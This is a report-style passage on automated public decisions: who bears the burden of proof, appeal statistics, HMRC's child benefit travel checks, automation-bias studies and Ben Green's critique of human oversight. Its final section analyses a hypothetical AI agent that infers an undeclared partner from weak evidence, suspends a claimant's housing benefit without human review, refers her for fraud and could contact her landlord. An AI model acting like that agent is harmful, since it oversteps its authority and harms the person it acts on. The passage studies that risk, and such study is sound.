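Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, and in 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system listed in the annex. The delay covers the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, so a person who invokes Article 86 before that date will probably hear that no system yet counts as high-risk.

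### Proposals to loosen the rules

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. The present text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions. The new text would instead state when organisations may make such decisions. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

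The Commission presents this change as a clarification, but it would remove a strong argument against automation, namely that a human could make almost any decision about a loan or a job instead. Human review and the right to contest would remain. The existing Article 22 continues to apply until Parliament and the member states agree to the change.

Britain has already relaxed its rules further. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make significant decisions by computer alone, without a contract, consent or specific legal authority for automation. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result.

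British law also now defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a nominal signature should not be enough to take a decision outside the definition. Decisions about disability benefits would still get stronger protection because they depend on health data. A wage-matching system like Robodebt might use no sensitive data, and the person affected would then depend on safeguards that mostly begin after the decision. If she were prosecuted in an English criminal court, the court would still presume that the computer was working.

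### When secrecy moved the burden to the employer

The idea that an opaque system should shift the burden of proof is older than AI. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in the same grade the same basic wage but added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training. Employees could not see how the company calculated them. Their union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that men in two grades earned on average 6.85% more than women.

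A woman at Danfoss could not tell which pay supplement treated her unfairly, because she did not know what made up her pay or anyone else's. In 1989 the Court of Justice ruled that where a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows a difference in average pay across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Otherwise women would have no effective way to enforce their right to equal pay.

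The workers in *Danfoss* needed evidence of a disparity as well as opacity, so the ruling does not require an organisation to justify every secret decision. The Court of Justice was more cautious in *Meister* (2012). A German company had twice declined to interview a well-qualified engineer. The court held that she had no right to learn whom the company had hired, but that its refusal to give her any information could count as one of the facts from which a court might presume discrimination.

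EU legislators have since gone further than *Danfoss* on pay. Under a 2023 directive that member states had to put into national law by June 2026, an employer that fails to meet its pay transparency duties must prove that it did not discriminate, unless the failure was clearly unintentional and minor. The worker no longer needs to produce statistics first. This is the clearest European example of a lack of transparency alone reversing the burden of proof, and an employer can avoid the reversal by publishing what the law requires.

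The same reasoning applies to algorithms that rank job applicants or select people for fraud checks. An outsider can sometimes count how many women or foreigners a system flags without knowing how it works, as the Dutch human rights institute did for childcare benefits. Such statistics are less helpful to someone who complains of a plain error, such as a payroll match that confuses her with another woman of the same name, because there may be no disadvantaged group to count.

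### New presumptions for defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways.

If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if defects of that kind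 typically cause such damage.

Another presumption applies when a system's complexity makes it excessively difficult, even after disclosure, for a person to prove how it failed. If she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. Seema Misra needed rules of this kind when she could not obtain the records of Horizon's faults, although she faced a criminal charge and was not claiming damages.

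However, the directive compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for work. It also excludes discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial loss, which make up most of the harm in the cases described so far.

Suppose faulty software wrongly flags a woman for fraud and stops her benefits for six months, so she loses €6,000. She cannot claim that sum from the software company under the directive. If the accusation causes her to develop depression, she may be able to claim for the illness, with the help of the new presumptions. In either case, she would need a different law to hold the agency responsible for using the software.

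A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of the gap. It covered fault-based claims, including discrimination claims where national law allowed them. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, if the company refused, would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Once a claimant had established fault, the court could have presumed that the fault led to the harmful output.

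Businesses objected that the proposal added to already complicated AI rules. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. Claimants with purely financial losses must therefore rely on national law, where they generally have to prove fault and causation without these presumptions.

The Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to people such as Uber drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give its reasons in writing. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must answer within two weeks. It must also correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or pay compensation if it cannot.

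The directive also reverses the burden of proof, but on employment status. If the facts suggest that a platform controls a worker, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. This may help a driver claim holiday pay or use national rules on unfair dismissal, but it does not by itself make the platform prove that the driver took a needless detour to raise a fare.

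### Canada asks applicants for evidence

Since 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to assess a system's likely impact before using it, tell people about it and explain the resulting decisions. Where the impact is high, a human must make the final decision. The directive covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them.

The best-known disputes concern Chinook, a tool that displays information from many visa applications in a spreadsheet and helps officers write up their decisions. Applicants suspected that it led officers to refuse applications in bulk with standard wording. The immigration department says that Chinook contains no AI and does not make decisions.

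Canada's Federal Court has asked applicants for clear evidence that using a software tool made the decision in their own case unfair. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an Iranian who was refused a work permit argued that the court could not accept a decision made with the Chinook software until the government explained how it affected outcomes. Justice Henry Brown held that the software's use was irrelevant, because an officer had made the decision and the court's task was to judge whether that decision was fair and reasonable.

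This makes some sense. In Canada, a person who challenges a decision must generally show that it was unreasonable, and the court can overturn a refusal whose reasons ignore the evidence, whatever tool the officer used. Working in a spreadsheet does not prove that an officer overlooked anything. Visa applicants are also asking for something new, whereas Robodebt's targets were told to repay money they had already received.

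But the applicant sees only the final reasons, so he cannot tell whether the officer read his documents or accepted a suggested paragraph. The department did not keep the working spreadsheets. Under the reasoning in *Danfoss*, a court might have asked for evidence that applicants could realistically find, such as a jump in refusals or identical wording in hundreds of files, and then required the department to explain it. Requiring proof about the individual case leaves applicants, much like the defendants in the Post Office prosecutions, without access to the evidence they need.

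### One flagged claimant in several countries

In a comparison published in the *Italian Journal of Public Law* in 2026, experts applied the law of their own jurisdictions to the same invented cases. Zußner and others discuss a case in which a government algorithm flags a Mr Capone for possible fraud. The authority asks him to prove that he was unemployed when he received unemployment benefit. He cannot, so the authority demands the money back and adds a penalty. Most of the people the algorithm flags are foreigners, and nobody outside the government can find out how it works.

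| Country | What stands in Capone's way | What may help him |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | He must prove that he was unemployed, and bias in the selection makes no difference | In a fraud case, the prosecution must prove that he was not entitled to the money |
| Netherlands | A challenge to the system itself belongs in a different court | Evidence that suggests discrimination moves the burden to the authority |
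| China | His unemployed people's association cannot join the case | The authority must show that the system does not discriminate unfairly |
| Estonia | He must prove discrimination and contest the repayment separately | He can complain to the equality commissioner |
| Austria | He has no right to the source code | The association can ask how many foreigners the system flagged |
| United Kingdom | The request for evidence probably makes the procedure fair | He can argue that taking the money is disproportionate |

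Under the German answer, if the evidence leaves it unclear whether Capone was unemployed, he must repay the money, but the prosecution has to drop the fraud case. The German experts add that he cannot keep money he was not entitled to just because the authority failed to check others who were equally at fault. The authority could still use what it found even if its screening method was unlawful.

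Dutch law gives Capone slightly more scope to challenge the authority. The Dutch experts think that in an exceptional case a court could refuse to let the authority use the results of a check, if the way it selected him fell far enough below what people may expect of a decent government. They also expect that the authority could keep its risk indicators secret but might have to provide statistics on the nationality of the people it flagged, which Capone could use to shift the burden of proof to the authority.

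China's rule, which puts the burden on the state, looks the most favourable on paper, but it is worth little if courts do not enforce it. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* found no case in which a Chinese citizen had obtained information in court about an algorithm that a public authority used. It also describes how officials in Henan province in 2022 gave people "red" Covid health codes to stop them from travelling to a protest.

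Access to the system varies just as much. French authorities must generally explain the algorithms behind individual decisions, and Ferrari Zumbini notes that a decision is void if it omits the required statement that an algorithm was involved. But France makes an exception for the prevention of offences, which would probably keep Capone from seeing the fraud system's rules. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in September 2025 that the non-profit Civio could have the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for a social subsidy. BOSCO applies eligibility rules, so the ruling may not extend to a secret fraud model.

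In a second invented case, a Mrs Lupin receives a demand for extra tax and a penalty for fraud, although her income and tax were the same as the year before. The tax authority can give no reason except that its algorithm flagged her. Zußner and Wang's *Case 5* (2026) shows that she would win in most of the countries. Courts in Italy, the Netherlands and Spain would annul the demand because it lacked reasons, while a German court would ask for the evidence behind it.

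Winning a case because the decision lacked reasons does not always end the dispute. A Dutch court could tell the tax authority to decide again with a better explanation, whereas a German tax court would work out the correct amount itself. Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* describes similar differences in a case where an online platform refuses a restaurant owner a pandemic payment without giving any reason. According to Ferrari Zumbini, English courts might let the authority supply reasons later, but Italian and Spanish courts would still annul the refusal.

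Lupin does better than Capone because the tax authority claims that she owes something and has to support that claim. The benefits authority treats Capone like a new applicant, so he has to support his own claim to the benefit. The quality of the software hardly affects either result. These results are experts' predictions, not judgments, and real cases would depend on details that the invented ones leave out.

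### Should opacity reverse the burden?

The case for reversing the burden of proof is that the organisation chose the system, controls the records and can improve both. If the person loses whenever the organisation cannot explain a decision, the organisation gains from keeping poor records. Making the organisation lose those cases instead gives it a reason to keep better ones.

The main objection to a general reversal of the burden of proof is that opacity is not evidence of error, since a statistical model may be impossible to explain and still be right more often than an official. A general reversal would also reward people who conceal their income well, because a benefits office may have no way to find out whether a claimant was working for cash.

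Suppose an agency issues 1,000 debt notices, of which 800 are correct and 200 are wrong. In 30% of each group, the evidence is too thin to show whether the debt is owed, and a tribunal decides the rest correctly. If the person bears the burden of proof, 60 people have to pay debts they do not owe. If the agency bears it, nobody does, but the agency cannot collect 240 real debts.

Suppose instead that 600 of the 1,000 notices are wrong. If the person bears the burden, 180 people now pay debts they don't owe. If the agency bears it, the agency loses 120 real debts. The effect of reversing the burden therefore depends on how accurate the system is, which nobody outside the agency can find out if the agency keeps the system secret. The agency can also reduce its losses by keeping better records. If these leave only 5% of cases unsettled, it loses 40 real debts in the first version instead of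 240.

This favours a narrower rule, like the one in *Kerr*, that shifts the burden of proof when an organisation withholds or fails to keep evidence it could reasonably have produced. The pay transparency rules and the Product Liability Directive both work roughly this way. An honest agency with a complicated model could still win by disclosing its data, tests and known faults.

Reversing the burden of proof about the software would not be enough for Capone. If the authority failed to prove that its algorithm was unbiased, a German court would still require him to prove that he had been unemployed. He needs the rule that the British commissioner applied in the case of the woman with the unrecorded phone call, under which whoever seeks repayment must prove the grounds for it.

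## How well appeals, human review and prior checks work in practice

An appeal protects only the people who bring one, and a human reviewer helps only if she notices the computer's mistake. Many laws depend on these safeguards, but evidence on how often people appeal or reviewers catch mistakes is limited. Some of the most detailed evidence concerns HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which tried three versions of the same check on child benefit between 2024 and 2026.

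### The child benefit checks

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further one. Recipients must normally live in the United Kingdom, but HMRC may not hear from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so some families emigrate and the payments continue. To find them, HMRC had the Home Office compare a list of claimants with its own records of international travel. These records come mainly from passenger details that airlines send in advance, so they show who planned to fly, whether or not they boarded. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes what followed.

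In the pilot, from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then checked them against PAYE, the payroll tax system, and removed 527 who still seemed to have a job in Britain. After a few other exclusions, HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the country. Anyone who did not reply lost the benefit. So even the pilot put the burden of proof on families, but only after HMRC had checked its own records.

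Before the first full rollout began in August 2025, HMRC had assessed its effect on eligible families as a "small additional administrational burden". The experienced staff were not available for the rollout, and HMRC thought the payroll check was too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. It also wrote a new 14-page letter, which it had not tested, for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. The letter contained 73 questions and asked for return travel tickets, three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a patient summary from a doctor.

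By October, HMRC had opened 23,794 Child Benefit enquiries and suspended payments in every one. Some of these families had never left the country. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a mother who missed her flight because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate. People in Northern Ireland often flew out from a local airport and came home through Dublin, so the Home Office had no record of their return. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that a senior official told MPs the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, too few to reveal the problem. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants in the rollout (90%) were eligible.

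HMRC noticed the problem in mid-October, when more claimants began to phone. It stopped opening new cases at the end of the month and ran a simplified payroll check on those already open. That check restored 5,327 payments. Other families could confirm over the phone that they lived in Britain, without sending documents.

When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it moved the payroll check back to the beginning, added ferry and rail journeys to the travel data, and asked for two kinds of evidence instead of four. Families now have a month to answer before HMRC suspends the benefit, and another month before it decides whether to end it. A family that never replies still loses the benefit, but only after two letters and a search of HMRC's own records. Marks reported that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July and closed about 650. In almost half of the closed cases, the family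 was ineligible.

Giving everyone in the first rollout four weeks' notice would have cost HMRC roughly £1 million in extra payments to the 9,300 or so ineligible claimants, assuming one child each and the current rate, and HMRC could have tried to recover the money. That is a small sum beside the £60 million that HMRC puts as the savings from the rollout. An internal HMRC document obtained by The Detail gave another reason for suspending payments first, which was to prompt people to get in touch. Suspension may well have that effect, but it uses the loss of income to make eligible families do HMRC's checking.

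### Why 54% and 38% are hard to compare

The National Audit Office calculated that 54% of the people HMRC investigated in the pilot were ineligible, against 38% in the first rollout. The missing payroll check cannot account for this gap, because the calculation for both stages includes the people the check cleared, whether HMRC cleared them before or after stopping their money.

The rollout also searched five years of travel, whereas the pilot had searched only the previous 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and discovered it only after the rollout had begun. A family that had spent four months abroad in 2021 might have been back for years, and some claims were for children born after the absence. HMRC also began to accept people's word over the phone. It thinks this explains the lower rate, and the National Audit Office agrees that it probably made eligibility easier to show. Some people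 who really had left may therefore have kept their benefit.

The missing check affected how many families lost money while HMRC investigated. The later payroll check cleared 5,327 people, but it was more lenient than the original. At the pilot's rate, the original check would have cleared about 3,000. Dropping it therefore probably caused several thousand needless suspensions, but the check would not have prevented the rest. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* points out that payroll records do not cover people who are self-employed or living on benefits. The month's notice matters more for them.

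The published number of wrongly suspended families has gone up and down:

| Date of count | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 | 1,109 | About 5,600 | Dunton |
| March 2026 | About 13,700 | About 9,600 | About 500 | The Detail |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 | National Audit Office |
| 27 July 2026 | About 14,400 | About 9,300 | About 100 | Marks |

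Part of the change was a correction. HMRC had wrongly counted cases that it had screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises an earlier letter from Marks. In *Child Benefit*, the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025) gave Parliament an even earlier count of 14,994 eligible families at the end of November, which was higher than the corrected figure for eight months later.

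Timing explains more, because eligible families had good reason to answer quickly and so dominated the early results. In HMRC's corrected series, the number of ineligible claimants rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February. Marks had told MPs in January that the people in the 5,600 open cases had not responded to letters or calls and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. A large part of the final ineligible group therefore probably never replied, although neither HMRC's table nor the National Audit Office's comparison counts these people separately.

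Failure to reply to a letter is better evidence here than it was in Michigan. A family that has emigrated will not see a letter sent to its old address, although the same is true of a family that has moved across town.

The two counts for April differ because they treat 507 people differently. HMRC first judged these people ineligible, and they asked it to reconsider. The National Audit Office counted them as undecided, while HMRC counted them as ineligible until it reversed its decision. Such reversals affect the share of people found ineligible. A ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* put the number of eligible people in the pilot at 933 out of 3,656, so nearly three-quarters were ineligible. The National Audit Office later counted 1,411 eligible people, and the ineligible share fell to 61% of enquiries.

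Based on the pilot, the government had expected gross savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, although that ratio includes some smaller schemes. The first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million HMRC had expected for the year. Marks now expects the long-term savings to be lower than the government's published estimate of £350 million.

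By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. It cited the small sum and the low number of complaints when describing claimants' experience. But families had to show financial loss or distress to get anything, and only about one in 280 of those wrongly suspended did, so the total is a poor measure of the harm done.

### Who appeals and who wins

In 2024, about 33 million people in the United States had Medicare Advantage, a form of public health insurance for older and disabled people that private companies run. Treatments often need the insurer's approval in advance. Insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals at least partly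 succeeded. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not software played a part.

The people who appeal are not a random sample, so we can't conclude that about 80% of all refusals were wrong. A doctor with a strong case and the right records is more likely to appeal, which would mean that the refusals nobody appealed were correct more often. But the patients who give up may be the sickest, with cases just as good. KFF adds that an insurer may reverse a refusal because the appeal supplied a document missing from the original request, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence the insurer had.

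The success rate of appeals reveals little about how many of the original decisions were wrong. Suppose two insurers each refuse 1,000 requests, and the first is wrong in 100 cases and the second in 800. At each insurer, 80 people with a wrongful refusal appeal and win, and 20 people with a correct refusal appeal and lose. Both insurers report 100 appeals and an 80% success rate, although the second made eight times as many mistakes.

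If appeals were decided correctly, the Medicare Advantage figures imply that between 9% and 98% of all refusals were at least partly wrong. Successful appeals amount to about 9% of refusals, which is the total if nobody else had a good case. The total rises to 98% if everyone who did not appeal had one. Only a check of the refusals that nobody appealed could narrow that range. An insurer could have independent doctors review 400 of them, chosen at random. If the doctors found mistakes in 20%, the true rate among unappealed refusals would probably be between 16% and 24%.

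Differences between companies are also hard to interpret. Centene reversed 95.5% of the refusals that people appealed and Kaiser only 51%, but Kaiser's patients appealed just 1.6% of refusals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that 67% of Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded in 2025, based on data from the largest insurers that covers only non-urgent requests. This rate is lower than in KFF's earlier data, but the two datasets cover different requests and companies, so the difference does not show that appeals have become harder to win. An insurer that reports a 0% success rate does not have to disclose whether it rejected every appeal or received none.

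British benefit claimants also often win their appeals. From April to June 2026, tribunals ruled for the claimant in 60% of the social security cases they decided at a hearing, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The rate was 67% for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the main disability benefit, and 45% for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes.

Most PIP decisions never reach a tribunal. A claimant must first ask the department to reconsider, and *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), a set of official statistics, shows that 34% of completed reconsiderations of initial decisions led to an appeal. The department conceded 19% of the appeals before a hearing. Tribunals overturned only 3% of all initial decisions. Neither this 3% nor the 67% is an error rate, though a minister can cite the first to argue that the system is accurate and a campaigner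 can cite the second to argue that it is not, much as the two sides did in *Mathews* fifty years ago.

Winning an appeal takes a long time. The tribunal took an average of 37 weeks to close a social security case, three weeks longer than a year before. It had 129,000 open cases at the end of June, up 63% in a year. At its current pace, it would need about a year to clear them even if nobody brought a new one.

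Still, 11.5% is a much higher appeal rate than Robodebt's one in 2,000, and these appeals led to some 380,000 corrections in a single year. Appeals are also useful because they give an agency known mistakes to study, though the people hearing them may not be able to trace a mistake to the software. In *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice*, Alshehri (2025) studied documents from British courts, tribunals and ombudsmen and identified their lack of technical expertise as one of the main obstacles to reviewing automated decisions, along with secrecy and gaps in regulation.

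### Whether officials correct the computer

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making in the child benefit checks. Staff opened every enquiry and suspended every payment. In the busiest week they opened 5,240 enquiries, under a procedure that no longer included checking the payroll record first. Staff lacked information that would have changed thousands of their decisions.

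*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half saw only sound advice, while the other half saw advice with deliberate mistakes in three of the six cases. Their average scores were 84.9% and 73.3% respectively, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors had the case details, the training and the authority to reject the advice, but many still followed it. The sample is small, though, and the flawed advice was wrong in half the cases, far more often than a hospital would knowingly accept.

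In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*). In the second experiment, 904 members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants showed no such pattern, but they took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination, so the result may not last or apply elsewhere.

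In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) asked about 1,400 recruitment and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The participants were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This is a serious problem for laws that rely on a human reviewer to catch bias case by case.

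The effort it takes to disagree also affects how well people review a system's output. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. Those who had to correct any mistake they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. Michigan's consultants would have made disagreeing even harder by requiring a manager's approval.

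Even a fairly good reviewer can make an accurate system worse. Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of those mistakes but also overrides 2% of the 980 correct decisions. She fixes 10 errors and adds about 20, so about 30 decisions are now wrong. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on which errors she adds. If all the cases are decisions to stop a benefit, she spares 10 people a wrongful loss and lets about 20 ineligible people keep their payments, which many would consider an acceptable result.

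Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, found across 106 experiments that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses were largest in tasks that involved making a decision. When people alone were better than the AI at the task, the combination did better than either. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most tested much weaker systems than those now in use.

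### Ben Green's argument and the replies

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, went further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty system. An agency can answer any objection by pointing to the official who has the final say, and if something goes wrong, it can blame that official instead of the people who bought or designed the software. In *Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin court allowed a secret score partly because a judge made the final decision.

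Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The public would then have a say before the agency could use the algorithm. In effect, the proposal would put the burden of proof about human review on the agency.

Reviewers do sometimes catch mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child protection hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account and other records. The study has the advantage over the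 experiments of examining real decisions, but it covers only one office and one kind of fault.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, object that a person can be involved for reasons other than accuracy, such as to take responsibility, treat someone with respect or slow the process down. They share Green's worry about people being there mainly to absorb blame, and argue that a law should specify what the person is there to do. This is useful advice because hearing someone out takes time and tact, while finding errors requires the underlying records.

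The child benefit scheme suggests a different difficulty with Green's proposal, which is that advance approval is worth much less if the agency can change the procedure afterwards without asking again. A cross-government board reviewed the results of the pilot before it recommended the full rollout. But the board's remit was data sharing, and HMRC did not tell it that staff had already decided to drop the payroll check, which had been a safeguard in the pilot. The board has since introduced an annual check in which agencies must declare such changes.

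### Explanations, and the feeling of fairness

An explanation might help an official or the affected person find a mistake. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model's response. They relied on the response more when it included an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A model's explanation may also fail to describe how it reached the answer, which is a separate problem.

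Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) found a similar result with a different kind of explanation in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Participants judged people's occupations from short biographies. They were shown an AI system's suggestion, and the words that had influenced it were highlighted. The highlighting changed how fair the system seemed and how often participants followed it, but it did not help them tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

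Explanations help when they make an AI's advice easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 731 people who solved mazes with an AI's help. People followed wrong advice less often when the explanation made checking the answer much quicker than solving the maze themselves. They weighed the effort of checking against what they stood to gain.

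The HMRC letters named the holiday for which the Home Office had no record of a return journey, so a parent who had never boarded the plane, or had come back by ferry, could see the mistake at once. But many parents then had to work through 73 questions and collect bank statements to show this. According to The Detail, advice groups later suggested simply asking people whether they had made the trip.

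An appeal route can also change how people feel about a decision without changing the decision. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues gave 267 people scenarios in which an algorithm decided on a loan. An explanation made participants feel better informed, and a chance to contest the result made the procedure seem fairer. Telling them that a human oversaw the algorithm had no detectable effect. The loans and appeals were hypothetical, so the study cannot show whether appeals would correct wrong decisions.

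Feeling fairly treated has some value in itself, and people may be more willing to use a procedure they trust. But an agency that measures satisfaction may mistake it for accuracy. A wrongly refused applicant who feels reassured is less likely to appeal, so the agency is less likely to learn of its mistake.

### When the side with the records loses by default

Few systems rule against an organisation for failing to respond. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin, is an exception. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, someone whose post or account a social media platform has removed can take the dispute to a certified outside body such as the centre. The centre needs to see the disputed material, which often only the platform still has. If the platform does not supply it, the centre can issue a default decision in the user's favour.

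The centre's first transparency report, in 2025, counted roughly 1,500 decisions. About three-quarters of them, including default decisions, went against the platform. That figure does not measure the share of removals that were wrong, because some of the posts behind the default decisions may have broken the platform's rules, just as some of the families who did not answer HMRC were still living in Britain.

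However, a default against a platform is fairer than one against a family. The platform knows about the dispute, holds the material and can avoid losing by sending it, while the family may never have received the letter. The European arrangement's weakness is that its decisions do not bind the platform, so a company that ignores a request for evidence can also ignore the result.

In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other two kinds of insurance that KFF examined have no such automatic review. Insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid plans run by private companies and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers are more careful with an appeal when they know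 an outsider will see it next. But the patients and treatments also differ between the three kinds of insurance, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to automatic review.

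## How AI agents come to act against individuals

Michigan's fraud software, Robodebt and HMRC's travel checks followed steps that officials had set in advance. An AI agent receives a goal, such as checking whether a benefit claim is still correct, and works out many of the steps itself. Those steps may include stopping someone's payments.

### One benefit claim from start to finish

Suppose a benefits agency tells an AI agent to look for claimants whose circumstances have changed. One claimant receives housing benefit as a single adult. Her half-brother stayed with her for three months last year and insured his car at her address.

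| What the agent does | How this affects someone |
|---|---|
| Reads her file, including an old note in which a caseworker wrote "partner present" | The man was her half-brother, but she has never seen the note and could not correct it |
| Searches insurance records and finds the same man's car at her address | The agency now holds data about the half-brother, who has never claimed anything from it |
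| Infers that she has an undeclared partner and adds this to her file | Officials who open the file later may take it as established |
| Writes to her, asking for proof within 14 days that she lives alone | She has to disprove something the agency has not shown |
| Judges her reply inadequate because she and the man have different surnames | No official has read her evidence |
| Suspends her payment | She cannot pay her rent |
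| Refers the case to the fraud team with a short summary | She becomes a suspect, and the summary names her half-brother as her partner |

The woman learns of the case only when the letter arrives. The agency would probably treat the suspension as the decision she can appeal, but the problem began earlier, with a caseworker's note and an inference. By the time she appeals, the fraud team has its own copy of that inference, so she may win back her payment and still be under investigation.

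An agent can be accurate at each step and still make mistakes in many cases, so an agency that tested each step separately might overestimate its accuracy. Suppose the agent makes five judgments in every case and gets each right 97% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, about 14% of cases, or 1,400 in every 10,000, contain at least one. Many of those mistakes would do no harm. However, the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the agent reads the woman's reply alongside its own earlier note about a partner. A wrong inference at the start makes a wrong judgment later more likely.

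### How agents differ from earlier systems

In Michigan, people could at least point to the fraud finding that had cost them money. An agent can harm someone without making anything that an agency would call a decision. Instead of suspending the payment, for example, the agent might email the woman's landlord to ask who lives in the flat. If the landlord concludes that she is in trouble and does not renew the lease, she has been harmed even though the agency has not refused her anything or taken anything from her.

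The agent also chooses its own evidence. Robodebt used the same kind of annual income figure for everyone, so a lawyer who understood the method in one case understood it in every case. The benefits agent might look at car insurance in one case and electricity use in another. Its action record, the stored trace of what it read, inferred and did, would show that it had searched the insurance data. The electoral register lists the half-brother in another town, but the record would not mention it because the agent never opened it. The woman could spot that omission only if she knew which databases the agent could have searched.

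This freedom can also help claimants. Unlike Michigan's multiple-choice questionnaire, an agent can handle a letter in the claimant's own words, and it can ask her employer for a record of her weekly wages. If the agency told it to, it could also run the payroll check that HMRC thought too complicated for temporary staff, on every case before writing to anyone.

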